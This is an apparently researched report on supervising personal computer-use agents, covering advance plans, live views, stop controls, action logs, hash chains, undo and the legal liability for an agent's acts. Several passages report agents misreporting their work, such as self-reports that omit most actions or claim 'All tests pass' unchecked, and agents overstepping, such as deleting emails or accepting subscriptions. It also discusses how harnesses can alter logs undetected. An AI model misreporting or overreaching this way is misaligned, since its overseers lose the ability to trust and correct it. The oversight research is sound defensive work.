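Notifications suit scheduled work better. If the agent sent a message at dinner time saying that the monthly claims would run at 11 pm, with a button to skip them, the user who set up the task in spring and changed jobs in August could stop them in time. The teenager on the family PC might also learn from such a message that the computer has an agent, but notifying him doesn't replace asking him first.

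### What users say they want

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), researchers at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, asked people about this in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*. They first reviewed nine agents and interviewed eight practitioners. They then gave 20 people an "agent" that was really a researcher in another room, moving the mouse. Each participant had it book a holiday rental or shop online. The researcher sometimes deliberately got stuck in a loop or chose the wrong option, and some tasks involved spending money or contacting a stranger.

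Participants wanted the agent's actions always visible on the screen, with a cursor that looked different from their own. But they generally agreed that they wouldn't watch closely in real life, because then the agent would save them little time. Some preferred to do other work and check on progress, time taken and whether each step had succeeded. One wanted no reports until the job was done.

These wishes are compatible if the display shows very little by default and lets the user expand the details, as one participant suggested. Participants also wanted to hear about the agent's decisions more than its clicks. One said he didn't need to know that it had clicked the only button on a page, but did want to know whenever it had to choose. Participants wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible.

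All 20 participants in the study worked for one large technology company and already knew something about AI agents, so other people may want more explanation or have less patience for it. The study also recorded preferences, and people can prefer a display that doesn't help them catch mistakes.

### A plan shown in advance

We need experiments to tell whether a display helps. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent in a study of 48 participants working on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how much the person took part.

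Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies. But once such an action appeared on the screen, participants with a plan weren't correspondingly better at correcting it. Across all four strategies, the choice had a more reliable effect on how many problematic actions participants faced than on how well they corrected them. Participants rated no single strategy best overall.

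One plausible explanation is that a plan gives the user time to remove a bad step before the agent starts, whereas during the run she has to recognize the problem while the agent keeps working. This fits participants' reports that whether they stepped in depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgment. The study is small for a comparison of four strategies, so it is better evidence that plans help than of how much they help.

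Experienced users seem to work in a similar way. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that they supervised agents partly before the work began, by setting limits and planning with the agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from older research on automated machinery, in which a supervisor plans, instructs, monitors, intervenes and learns. It argues that with AI agents, most of the supervisor's useful work moves to planning and instruction before the run and learning after it.

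For the expense claims, a useful plan would fit on a phone screen:

> I'll match 12 receipts to claims and file them on the portal. I expect to open about 15 emails from the hotel and the rail company. Two receipts don't show a project. **Shall I leave those as drafts?**

The user can read this in twenty seconds and answer before bed. She would skim a list of forty clicks, even though it would be more complete. Several participants in Apple's study wanted the plan to highlight risky steps such as payments. Some thought a plan was worthwhile only for long or unfamiliar tasks.

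However, the agent may abandon its plan when the portal doesn't look as predicted. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that even experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. The software should tell the user when the agent departs from the plan and, where it can, turn the plan into enforced limits like Progent's.

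### Watching the agent live

A live view gives users the most information but also requires the most attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. Supervision helped, mainly because people often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But the display showed the agent's written plan beside its actions on the page, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Supervisors also became less aware of the manipulative designs because they were busy following the agent.

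Text is no easier to follow. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five agents had to work together to find which two US presidents were born farthest apart from east to west. The answer is two words long, but the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take the user half an hour to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. Several of the software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed skipped the reasoning their agents displayed, or gave up on it, because it took too much time or attention.

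A recording of every click may also miss the important step. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single command can combine many small operations, so one mistake can have larger consequences. If the agent renames forty receipts with a script, the user has nothing to watch until all forty names have changed.

Passi and Singh recommend "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning the display should pick out the signs of trouble a person can still act on. Their example comes from a biology laboratory that tests agents on data about walking fruit flies. A fly's left and right front legs alternate, so a researcher there plots the two as a red line and a blue line. If the lines don't alternate, he can tell at a glance that something has gone wrong. The plot doesn't catch every error, though, and the lines still look fine when an agent shifts every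 label by one video frame.

The equivalent for the expense claims might be a single line, such as "7 of 12 claims filed, $1,140 so far, 0 emails sent." The user would immediately notice a total of $11,400 or any sent email, but the line wouldn't reveal a wrong project code. As with prompts, the surrounding software, not the agent, should supply the figures. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) makes a related proposal to organize the display around the user's "mandate", or how she expects the agent to carry out the task, because raw lists of actions leave her to work out what matters.

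Full live viewing still makes sense for short, sensitive stretches, since users can realistically watch for thirty seconds but not for an hour. OpenAI advises Codex users to stay present when the agent handles payment, security or account settings. One of Apple's participants wanted the agent to handle the login and payment details on its own and stop just before the final button.

### Can people supervise a fast agent for long?

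Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that users mostly can't oversee an agent by watching it work, and that trying makes them worse at it. An agent produces more material than a person can read, and the user has to judge each step while remembering the plan and what has happened so far. If the agent is usually right, she has little to do, so her attention drifts. She also gets less practice at the task itself and becomes less able to recognize the agent's mistakes.

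In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when she has to step in. Passi and Singh similarly think that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people get complacent. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that developers who treat a tired user's quick approval as a sign of good work may end up training agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

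The claim that users' attention fades is well supported. In a recent example, testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The loss of skill is less certain for computer-use agents, because Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and early findings about people who write essays with AI. Someone who has filed her own expenses for ten years won't forget how in a month. They describe the training loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

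People may also stop paying attention without noticing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of how 12 people used AI in everyday life. Participants could later describe having checked an agent's work less, but they didn't necessarily notice this at the time. A user's feeling that she is monitoring an agent is therefore weak evidence that she is.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies. Some would suit a person with one agent:

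- She writes down her own answer before seeing the agent's.
- The agent finishes a batch of related work and presents it for review together.
- Software checks whatever doesn't need human judgment, such as whether each claim matches its receipt.

Other measures are for employers, including breaks, shifts, regular practice without AI, and planted errors that test whether a supervisor is still alert. The researchers who propose these measures admit that monitoring supervisors this way is workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike tools designed to slow them down. Passi and Singh put more of the burden on companies. They say developers should supply usable controls and selective information, and employers should assign oversight only to people with the time, training and authority to do it.

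A natural reply is that users don't need to watch an agent continuously if software can alert them at the right moment. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats supervision as a problem of rationing attention among many agents, which is the only workable approach for someone running twenty.

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the reply but don't think better tools are enough, because explanations can be wrong and can steer the reader. In Yan's experiment, for example, participants let through nearly half of the overreaching actions the automated reviewer had shown them. With well-timed alerts, users don't have to find the risky action themselves, but they still have to think about it.

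Selective alerts can probably be enough for one person with one agent if the alerts are rare and enforced limits already rule out the worst actions. The case for them is much weaker when an employee has to answer alerts from many agents all day. Alerts also require someone to be available to answer them. Microsoft is previewing a system in which a computer-using agent contacts a person chosen in advance when it needs confirmation or information. When nobody can answer, the right default is to refuse actions that need approval. Hermes does this for clicks and typing, unless the user has turned approvals off.

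### When does an interruption help?

Alerts can also come too early, because agents fix many of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks and found 1,403 errors. In one run, an agent looking for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed at the next step and later returned to the airline's page to try again.

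The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%) without help. The recovery rate was 54.8% on a set of mostly desktop tasks and 32.8% on a set of web tasks, though the two sets of runs used different models and software. Recovery typically took two steps in the first set and three in the second. A user alerted to every error would often find that the agent had already recovered by the time she checked.

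But some recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, but only 18.0% of those in which they fixed only some and 20.6% of those in which they fixed none. So an agent that has recovered from two errors but is stuck on a third still needs help.

Duan and colleagues built software that predicts whether an agent will recover from an error. Depending on the model, it caught between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent failed to fix, and about 70% of its warnings were right. Alerts based on these predictions would spare users many pointless interruptions but miss many cases where they could help. The researchers didn't test whether stepping in improved the results.

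The recordings come from models released in 2025 and early 2026. On tasks where every model in the comparison made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8%. Current agents may well do better, which would make waiting more attractive.

Waiting to alert the user is a poor policy, though, when she can't undo the agent's actions. It is also a poor policy for overreach, which often doesn't interfere with the task, so the agent has no failed step to notice. A reasonable rule is to let the agent retry for a few steps if the user could undo everything it is doing, and to alert her if it is still stuck.

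### What makes a stop control effective?

The number of unwanted actions an agent completes before it stops is roughly n = r × (t₁ + t₂), where r is how many it completes per minute, t₁ is how long the user needs to notice, and t₂ is how long she then needs to stop it. If the agent deletes 20 emails a minute, and she needs two minutes to notice and three to stop it, she loses 100 emails. Better visibility shortens t₁, and a better stop control shortens t₂. A cap also helps. If the agent must wait for her after ten deletions, she loses at most ten emails, even if she is asleep.

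To shorten t₂, users need a stop control that works from another device. In Claude Code, pressing Esc anywhere on the Mac stops the current action. This works well for someone sitting at the Mac, but it doesn't help someone who has only a phone, as Summer Yue did. A remote stop can also fail if the computer loses its connection, so the agent's software could check in with the service every minute and pause if it gets no response.

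The stop command must also bypass the model and go to the surrounding software, which ends the process and refuses further actions. If the user types "stop" into the chat, the model has to interpret the message, and it may misread it or carry on with a long series of commands. Anthropic says the Esc key press never reaches the app on the screen, so planted instructions can't use it to dismiss a dialog.

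Stopping one process may not be enough when the agent has started helpers, scheduled a retry or moved part of the job to a cloud computer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the same problem in much larger systems, which run across many machines and can't be shut down from one place. Companies are therefore combining tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. The user's stop button should likewise cancel helpers and retries and suspend the agent's access to her mailbox and the portal. The stop should also stay in force. For example, when someone touches the keyboard while Codex is using a locked Mac, Codex can't unlock the machine again until the user has unlocked it herself.

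Finally, when a user stops the agent, she should be able to see what it has and hasn't done. Claude Code brings back the hidden apps and returns control to her, but this doesn't tell her whether the agent had just submitted a claim. If she stops it after it presses Submit but before the portal confirms, she and the agent may both be unsure whether the claim went through. The software should then list what the agent finished, what it hadn't started and what is uncertain, so that she knows to check the portal before filing that claim again. When nothing is going wrong, a separate pause button can let the agent complete the current step first, so that it isn't left half done.

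Taking over is useful when the task needs something only the user should supply. Hermes can show its separate desktop in a window where the user takes control to log in or enter a security code. Some of Apple's participants wanted the screen to dim or change visibly when control changed hands, so that it was clear who was in charge. When the user hands control back, the agent should look at the screen again before acting, since she may have changed something.

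A user can test most of this in five minutes. She can give the agent a harmless job, such as renaming copies of old receipts, stop it from her phone halfway through, and check what it has left behind.

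## What should be recorded, and can users rely on the record?

Users need a record that the agent didn't write, because an agent's own summary tends to leave out most of what it did. An action log, which the surrounding software writes as each action happens, is much better evidence. But it can also have gaps, and people often miss mistakes even when they have a detailed record.

Suppose a user wakes up to this message: "I searched your mailbox, signed in to the portal, filed ten claims and saved two as drafts." Even if this self-report is true, she can't tell from it what else the agent did. A bookkeeper would owe her proper accounts as well as a note, and an agent's closest equivalent to those accounts is its action log.

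### How much does a self-report leave out?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared self-reports with logs in a public collection of 5,851 sessions, in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls. The researchers had an AI model split each agent's final message into separate claims, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matches:

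Om = 1 − m/n

Here n is the number of actions in the log and m is the number that some claim refers to.

Suppose the expense run took 44 actions. The agent searched the mailbox once, opened 16 emails and 12 receipts, downloaded an invoice, emailed the hotel, signed in to the portal, filed ten expense claims and saved two drafts. Its message contains four claims, so m is 4 and omission is 1 − 4/44, or 0.91.

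Across the 5,115 sessions with both records, the self-reports left out 90.6% of actions on average, mentioning only about one in eleven. The median session had 59 actions, and the median self-report made four claims.

The formula overstates omission by counting "filed ten claims" as one action, when any reader would take it to cover ten. If all ten filings and both drafts count, m rises to 14 and omission falls to 0.68. The 30 actions still missing include sending the email to the hotel and opening a letter from her doctor, one of the 16 emails the agent opened. She would probably want to know about those two more than any of the others.

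In a second test, an AI model tried to list the types of action in a session, such as reading files or running commands, from the self-report alone. Its lists scored an average of 0.20 against the real logs, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests that users can't rely on a self-report to learn what types of action an agent took.

A self-report can be short without being deceptive. One that covered all 59 actions would be as long as the log, and few people would read it. But it matters which actions the agent chooses to mention. Only 0.3% of the tool calls, or about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. A self-report could mention every one of these and still be short. An agent with access to a mailbox would have more to list, since it can't take back an email.

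Some self-reports also claimed more than the agent had done. In one case that the researchers checked by hand, the agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files. The study can't show how common this is, because the AI model used to judge whether the log supported each claim failed validation. On a sample of 99 claims, it agreed with a human only 56% of the time, and it accepted 67% of the claims compared with the human's 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's finding that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. The same model did some of the matching for the omission figure, but its leniency would make that figure too low.

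Users can't infer from a short self-report that something went wrong. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Self-reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it, so a match between the two doesn't confirm that the agent followed the plan. However, this comparison covered only the types and order of actions, so it doesn't show that the self-reports contained false statements.

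All of these results come from coding agents, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. The researchers looked for similar recordings of agents that operate screens, but one collection lacked the agents' own text and they didn't process the other in time. Omission could be higher for agents that operate screens, since they need more actions for the same job.

### Do people find errors when they have the record?

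*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that displays its plan, a description of each action and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the existing display while the agent worked on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three participants noticed. The displayed record looked like a log but was partly the agent's own account. In another task, the record listed three items as added to a food order. The participant believed it, but the order contained only two of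 them.

The second study tested three ways of summarizing a finished run: a flowchart of the steps, a text with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable.

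For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the evidence in the full record and compared the new display with the original. Twelve participants judged four answers on each display. They got 37 of 48 right (77.1%) with the new display and 35 (72.9%) with the original, which isn't a meaningful gain. When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the original. But when they missed one, they were more confident in the wrong verdict, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. With so few participants, even the gain in speed could be due to chance.

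The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on what the agent reported, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent was wrong to say it had been met. A tick should depend on evidence from outside the agent, such as the portal's confirmation page.

*Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) reports a larger experiment that helps explain why people miss errors. Thirty-six people each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent while smart glasses tracked their eyes. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The researchers distinguish perceived oversight (how confident and thorough people felt), behavioral oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect).

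Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 65 attempts they did some checking beyond what the task required, but only 35 attempts produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant misread it. Confidence was a poor guide to success, since participants rated theirs 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed attempts (79%). Eye movements didn't reliably separate success from failure either. Time was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes for the defects people fixed and 5.8 minutes for the others.

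The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% is a poor guide to how often people would catch a bad expense claim. But the same difficulty could easily arise with expenses. Suppose the hotel refunded one night after sending its invoice, and the agent claimed the full amount. The user could compare every claim with its receipt and find nothing wrong, and she would need to check her card statement to find the refund.

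A good record should therefore point her to the checks that could reveal a problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome that no action in the log verifies. "Filed ten claims" could link to ten confirmation pages, or carry a note that the agent never opened them. The software could also start the list with actions that sent information to someone, that she can't undo, or that weren't in the plan. In the 44-action run, the hotel email and the doctor's letter would then be near the top.

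### What should a log entry contain?

These four entries could come from the same night. The last records an attempt the software blocked, which belongs in the log because it shows what the agent tried to do.

| Time | Action and target | Data sent | Permission relied on | Who approved | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:06 | Opened a letter from her doctor | Full text, to the AI company | Read email | Nobody, for this message | No |
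| 02:11 | Emailed the hotel | Her name and dates of stay | Send email | She did, in a standing rule for hotels she has booked | No |
| 02:19 | Submitted a $180 hotel claim | Amount and receipt | Use the portal | She did, when she set the task | Until her employer pays on Friday |
| 02:24 | Tried to delete a receipt | None | None | Nobody, so the software blocked it | Nothing to undo |

The permission and the approval need separate columns because an agent can have one without the other. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm whose policy requires a person to authorize every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. For one such email, the agent's log shows that someone clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching authorization. Zhao concludes that the email broke the policy, whatever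 the person who clicked intended.

The recorded approval should also specify the recipient and content. If the user approved an email to the hotel and the agent sent it to the booking company, an entry that reads "approved: yes" would mislead her. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Kasselman et al. (2026) list seven minimum items for a log, including the agent's identity, the user it acts for, the action it requested and whether the system allowed it. Zhao points out that the draft's successor still doesn't require details such as the recipient. That would be a serious gap in a personal agent's log.

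Entries also have to make sense to the user. "Clicked at 412, 380" is useless a day later, so the software should record the name of the button, which it can often get from the accessibility tree.

### Could the log be wrong?

A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each new fingerprint depends on both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

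hₖ = H(eₖ, hₖ₋₁)

As a toy example, suppose the entries are claims for $12, $45 and $30, and the software makes each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the new amount and keeping the last two digits. Starting from 0, the fingerprints are 12, 29 and 33. If someone later changes $45 to $54, the fingerprints become 12, 38 and 96. Anyone who wrote down the final 33 can tell that something has changed. This toy version is easy to cheat, but no one knows a practical way to cheat a real function such as SHA-256.

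Someone who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), which describes a gateway that checks agents' actions, notes that this can be detected only if the latest fingerprint is also stored somewhere else. The agent's software could send it to the user's phone each night.

A hash chain also can't reveal an action that the software never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making an agent's harness omit or invent a message in its own record. The hash chain detected no problem in any of the 28 runs. In all 16 agent frameworks the paper examined, only the harness wrote the record. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs, SWE-agent, a popular harness, refused tool calls that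 the model had requested and didn't record them.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and gave every copy to three people. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. Comparing the record with a second log, kept outside the harness, worked far better. The second log recorded the traffic to and from the model, the programs that started and the files that changed. In the strictest test, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

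The user already has a few other records to check the agent's log against. If the log lists ten claims and the portal shows eleven, the log is missing one. She can also use her card statement and her Sent folder, though an agent with full access to her mail could delete sent messages. It is harder to check what the agent read, since opening an email leaves little trace. The AI company may have a copy of the text its model received, and Dai and colleagues found that one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls exactly matched their own log. But many users would rather the company didn't keep those copies.

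For a user with one laptop, the most useful protection is probably to keep the log where the agent can't write to it. A hash chain is easy to add, but it matters more when an employer or a court has to trust a log that someone else kept.

### Records for people other than the user

The stranger who drove to Matt Robb's house to buy a keyboard had no access to Robb's log, and it would have been little help to him by then. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, consider what other people need to know about agents, including the companies that run them and regulators. They assess three measures:

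- Activity logs record some of what goes into and comes out of an agent, because people may recognize harm only long afterwards.
- Real-time monitoring checks an agent's behavior as it happens and can flag or block some actions, such as payments above a set amount.
- Agent identifiers tell the other party that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one.

Identifiers would do the most for bystanders. If the message "Yep I'm here!" had been labeled as written by an AI agent, the buyer might have asked for confirmation before waiting outside. Monitoring works best when an action clearly breaks a rule, as Chan acknowledges in a post also called *Visibility into AI Agents*. It would therefore miss a lot of ordinary overreach, which is often ambiguous.

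The company that runs an agent is well placed to do all this because it can see the agent's inputs and outputs. But people who run agents on their own hardware would have to do the logging themselves, and may not bother. Chan suggests that a service such as a bank could require a digital signature from any agent that uses it. But he warns that services might then accept only agents from approved companies, so users couldn't choose one that served them better.

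Chan and colleagues call for more study before anyone adopts these proposals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has since taken up parts of them. It treats logs and identifiers as foundational, and recommends a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent. That would let the user tell whether the message to the hotel came from her own agent or from a helper it had started.

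### Is the log itself a form of surveillance?

A complete log of the expense run would contain the doctor's letter, the user's travel dates and perhaps a screenshot of a colleague's private message. Anyone who obtained it would learn more about her than the agent needed for the task. An employer could also use the log to monitor its staff. Chan and colleagues recognize this danger, which is a good reason to record less, but with no log she would have to rely on the agent's self-report.

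Most of the useful information is in the short entries rather than the full content they refer to. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to check a particular claim, and his sample entries identify an attachment by its fingerprint, a hash of the file, instead of storing a copy. A user who still has the file can use the fingerprint to show that it is the one the agent sent. But fingerprints don't hide short, guessable items such as salaries, because someone could hash every plausible salary until one matched.

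Local storage keeps the log away from the AI company and from anyone who breaks into its servers. It works less well for a cloud agent, which runs on the company's computers. The company could encrypt a cloud agent's log with a key that only the user has, but it would still see the activity while the agent was running.

The software can redact information before or after it writes an entry. Beforehand, it could leave out passwords and card numbers and take screenshots only of the window the agent is using. Kodathala's system can remove information later by erasing an entry's encrypted contents while keeping the entry itself, so the hash chain stays intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts contents by default and can disclose one event without revealing the rest. A user could then show her employer the entry for a disputed claim and keep the doctor's letter private.

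Deciding how long to keep a log is harder. Deleting everything after a week protects her privacy, but her employer may question a claim six months later. A reasonable default is to delete screenshots and message contents once she has reviewed the run, or after 30 days if she never does. The short entries could stay until her employer can no longer dispute the claims. If the law requires a longer period, the software should display that requirement.

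A user should be able to read, search, export and delete her log without asking the company. On a shared computer, each person should see only the entries for their own account. An employer who can read the log should tell staff so before they use the agent. A colleague who appears in a screenshot still has no control over it, which is another reason to take few screenshots.

### What can undo restore?

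*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls tools that void or undo an agent's actions "rollbacks". Rollbacks are most reliable for files on the user's own computer, provided the software saved the earlier version. If an agent renames forty receipts, the log must include all forty old names so that they can be restored.

The software generally has to undo changes in reverse order. Suppose the agent renamed "scan 1" to "hotel" and then "scan 2" to "scan 1". The software can't simply undo the first change first, because another file now has the name "scan 1". Undoing can also destroy newer work. If the user has added notes to a file since the agent changed it, restoring the old version would erase them, so the software should show her the conflict and let her choose.

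On other people's systems, undoing an action usually means taking another to make up for it. She can withdraw a claim, but the portal may still show that she filed it. She can cancel a booking, perhaps for a fee. Once her employer has paid a mistaken claim, she has to repay the money and explain what happened. Sometimes no second action will help, as with the gym member's lost place on the waiting list, Summer Yue's deleted emails, or anything private that an agent has already sent to someone.

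Developers can make some of these actions reversible by delaying them. An email to a hotel written at 2:11 could wait in the outbox until 8:00, and the delay would rarely matter. Deleted files could go to the trash for 30 days. But software can restore a deleted file only if it has kept a copy, so a longer undo period means keeping private material longer. The user should be able to shorten this period for sensitive folders.

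Before she undoes a whole night's work, the software should tell her what will and won't come back:

> **Undo last night's run?** This will restore 12 file names, delete 2 drafts and withdraw 9 of the 10 claims. It can't withdraw the tenth claim, which your employer has already paid, or recall the email to the hotel.

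## Who answers for an unwatched agent, and what do regulators require?

In the US, an agent can probably commit its user to a contract even when she isn't watching. It is much less certain that she can recover any resulting loss from the company that supplied the agent. Regulators have begun to publish guidance on agents, but most of it is voluntary. The EU's rules on human oversight and logging generally don't cover an agent that files someone's expenses.

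### When does an agent's act bind its user?

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer an electronic action without a person's review. *Section 14* of the act, as enacted by the Massachusetts Legislature, lets the electronic agents of two parties form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing.

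AI agents arguably fit this definition, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the US law firm Proskauer. UETA's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, so they attributed its acts to the person using it. They foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and left that case to the courts.

Suppose the user's agent looks for the missing invoice on the booking company's website. Only members can download invoices, so at 2:20 am the agent accepts a free trial that turns into a $15 monthly subscription. The user finds out when a charge appears on her card.

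The booking company has a good argument that she owes the money, since its website and her agent were both electronic agents and she had left hers signed in with a saved card. She has several replies, but none is certain to work.

Section 14 allows a contract to form without anyone's awareness, but whether one has formed still depends on ordinary contract law. The user could argue that she never authorized a subscription, much as Frank Koricic had no authority to sign his mother's arbitration agreement. But a human agent can bind his principal through apparent authority if the principal has led the other party to reasonably believe that he may act for her. A signed-in account with a saved card might create that belief. And if a court sees the AI agent as the user's tool, it may not consider authority at all.

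Section 10 of UETA also lets an individual cancel a transaction if she made an error while dealing with the other side's electronic agent and had no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, return what she received, and not have benefited from it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* treats this as a significant protection for people whose AI agents buy the wrong thing. That reading seems too generous, because the drafters' official comment limits the rule to errors by individuals and leaves an electronic agent's errors mainly to the general law of mistake. She may also have benefited already if her agent used the membership to download her invoice.

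Consumer law may help her more. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 federal law, bars companies from charging for this kind of subscription online without clearly disclosing the terms and getting the consumer's express informed consent. Courts have no settled rule on whether an agent's click counts as her consent. In the EU, she could normally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, but a free trial can easily last longer than that.

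If she has to pay the booking company, she may try to recover the money from the agent's provider. Proskauer expects courts to look first at the provider's terms of service. In their terms, early AI device makers generally disclaimed responsibility for what their products did and asked users to cover any resulting claims. Courts can refuse to enforce terms that are too well hidden or grossly unfair. She would have a better case if the provider had built the agent to favour a business partner, though Proskauer doubts that this alone would shift the liability.

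*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes dividing such losses based on the interaction log. In one example, a user asks an agent to help with networking at Davos, and the agent agrees to pay for a sponsorship. The developer may be liable if the agent could make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step, while a user who knowingly gave it blanket authority to pay may share the blame. By this reasoning, the provider would bear most of the cost of the subscription if its agent could start recurring payments without being asked. This proposal is not current law.

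Other legal systems also attribute an agent's actions to a person or organization. A 2024 model law from the UN's trade-law commission attributes automated actions to the people who use the systems, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that courts will hold a government department responsible for its agent's actions if the department configured the agent, gave it credentials and presented it to citizens as acting for the department. In the UK, a business is responsible for an AI agent's actions as it would be for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026). That principle protects consumers who deal with the business, but it doesn't establish what a private user owes when her own agent overreaches.

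A user can also be bound by terms that changed after her agent accepted them. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) proposes that agents record which clause of a service's terms they considered before each action, and why they thought the action complied. He once built a system that recorded which version of the terms each person had accepted, and found that the median user spent under four seconds on the acceptance screen. An agent can at least read all the terms, but the reasons it gives would be self-reported and would need to be checked against the action log.

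### Is permission enough when a website objects?

A website doesn't have to accept an agent just because a user gave it permission, but the website may be unable to use computer-crime law to keep the agent out. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026).

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When the user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity chose not to have the browser announce that an agent was active. Such an announcement would have let Amazon block the agent.

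Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal claim required Amazon to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon while the case continued. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that kept triggering messages through Facebook, with its users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop.

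The appeals court put her order on hold and then overturned it on 4 August. The judges reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or company, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Only the user's browser contacted Amazon's servers, so the user accessed them. Perplexity did not access them merely by receiving the user's screenshots and sending back instructions. The court distinguished the Facebook case partly because the judges there had assumed that Power Ventures accessed the site and had mostly discussed whether that access was authorized. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users accomplices to a crime. The California claim failed for the same reason.

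In August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August ruling therefore stands, and the lawsuit returns to the district court, where Amazon can try to build a stronger record.

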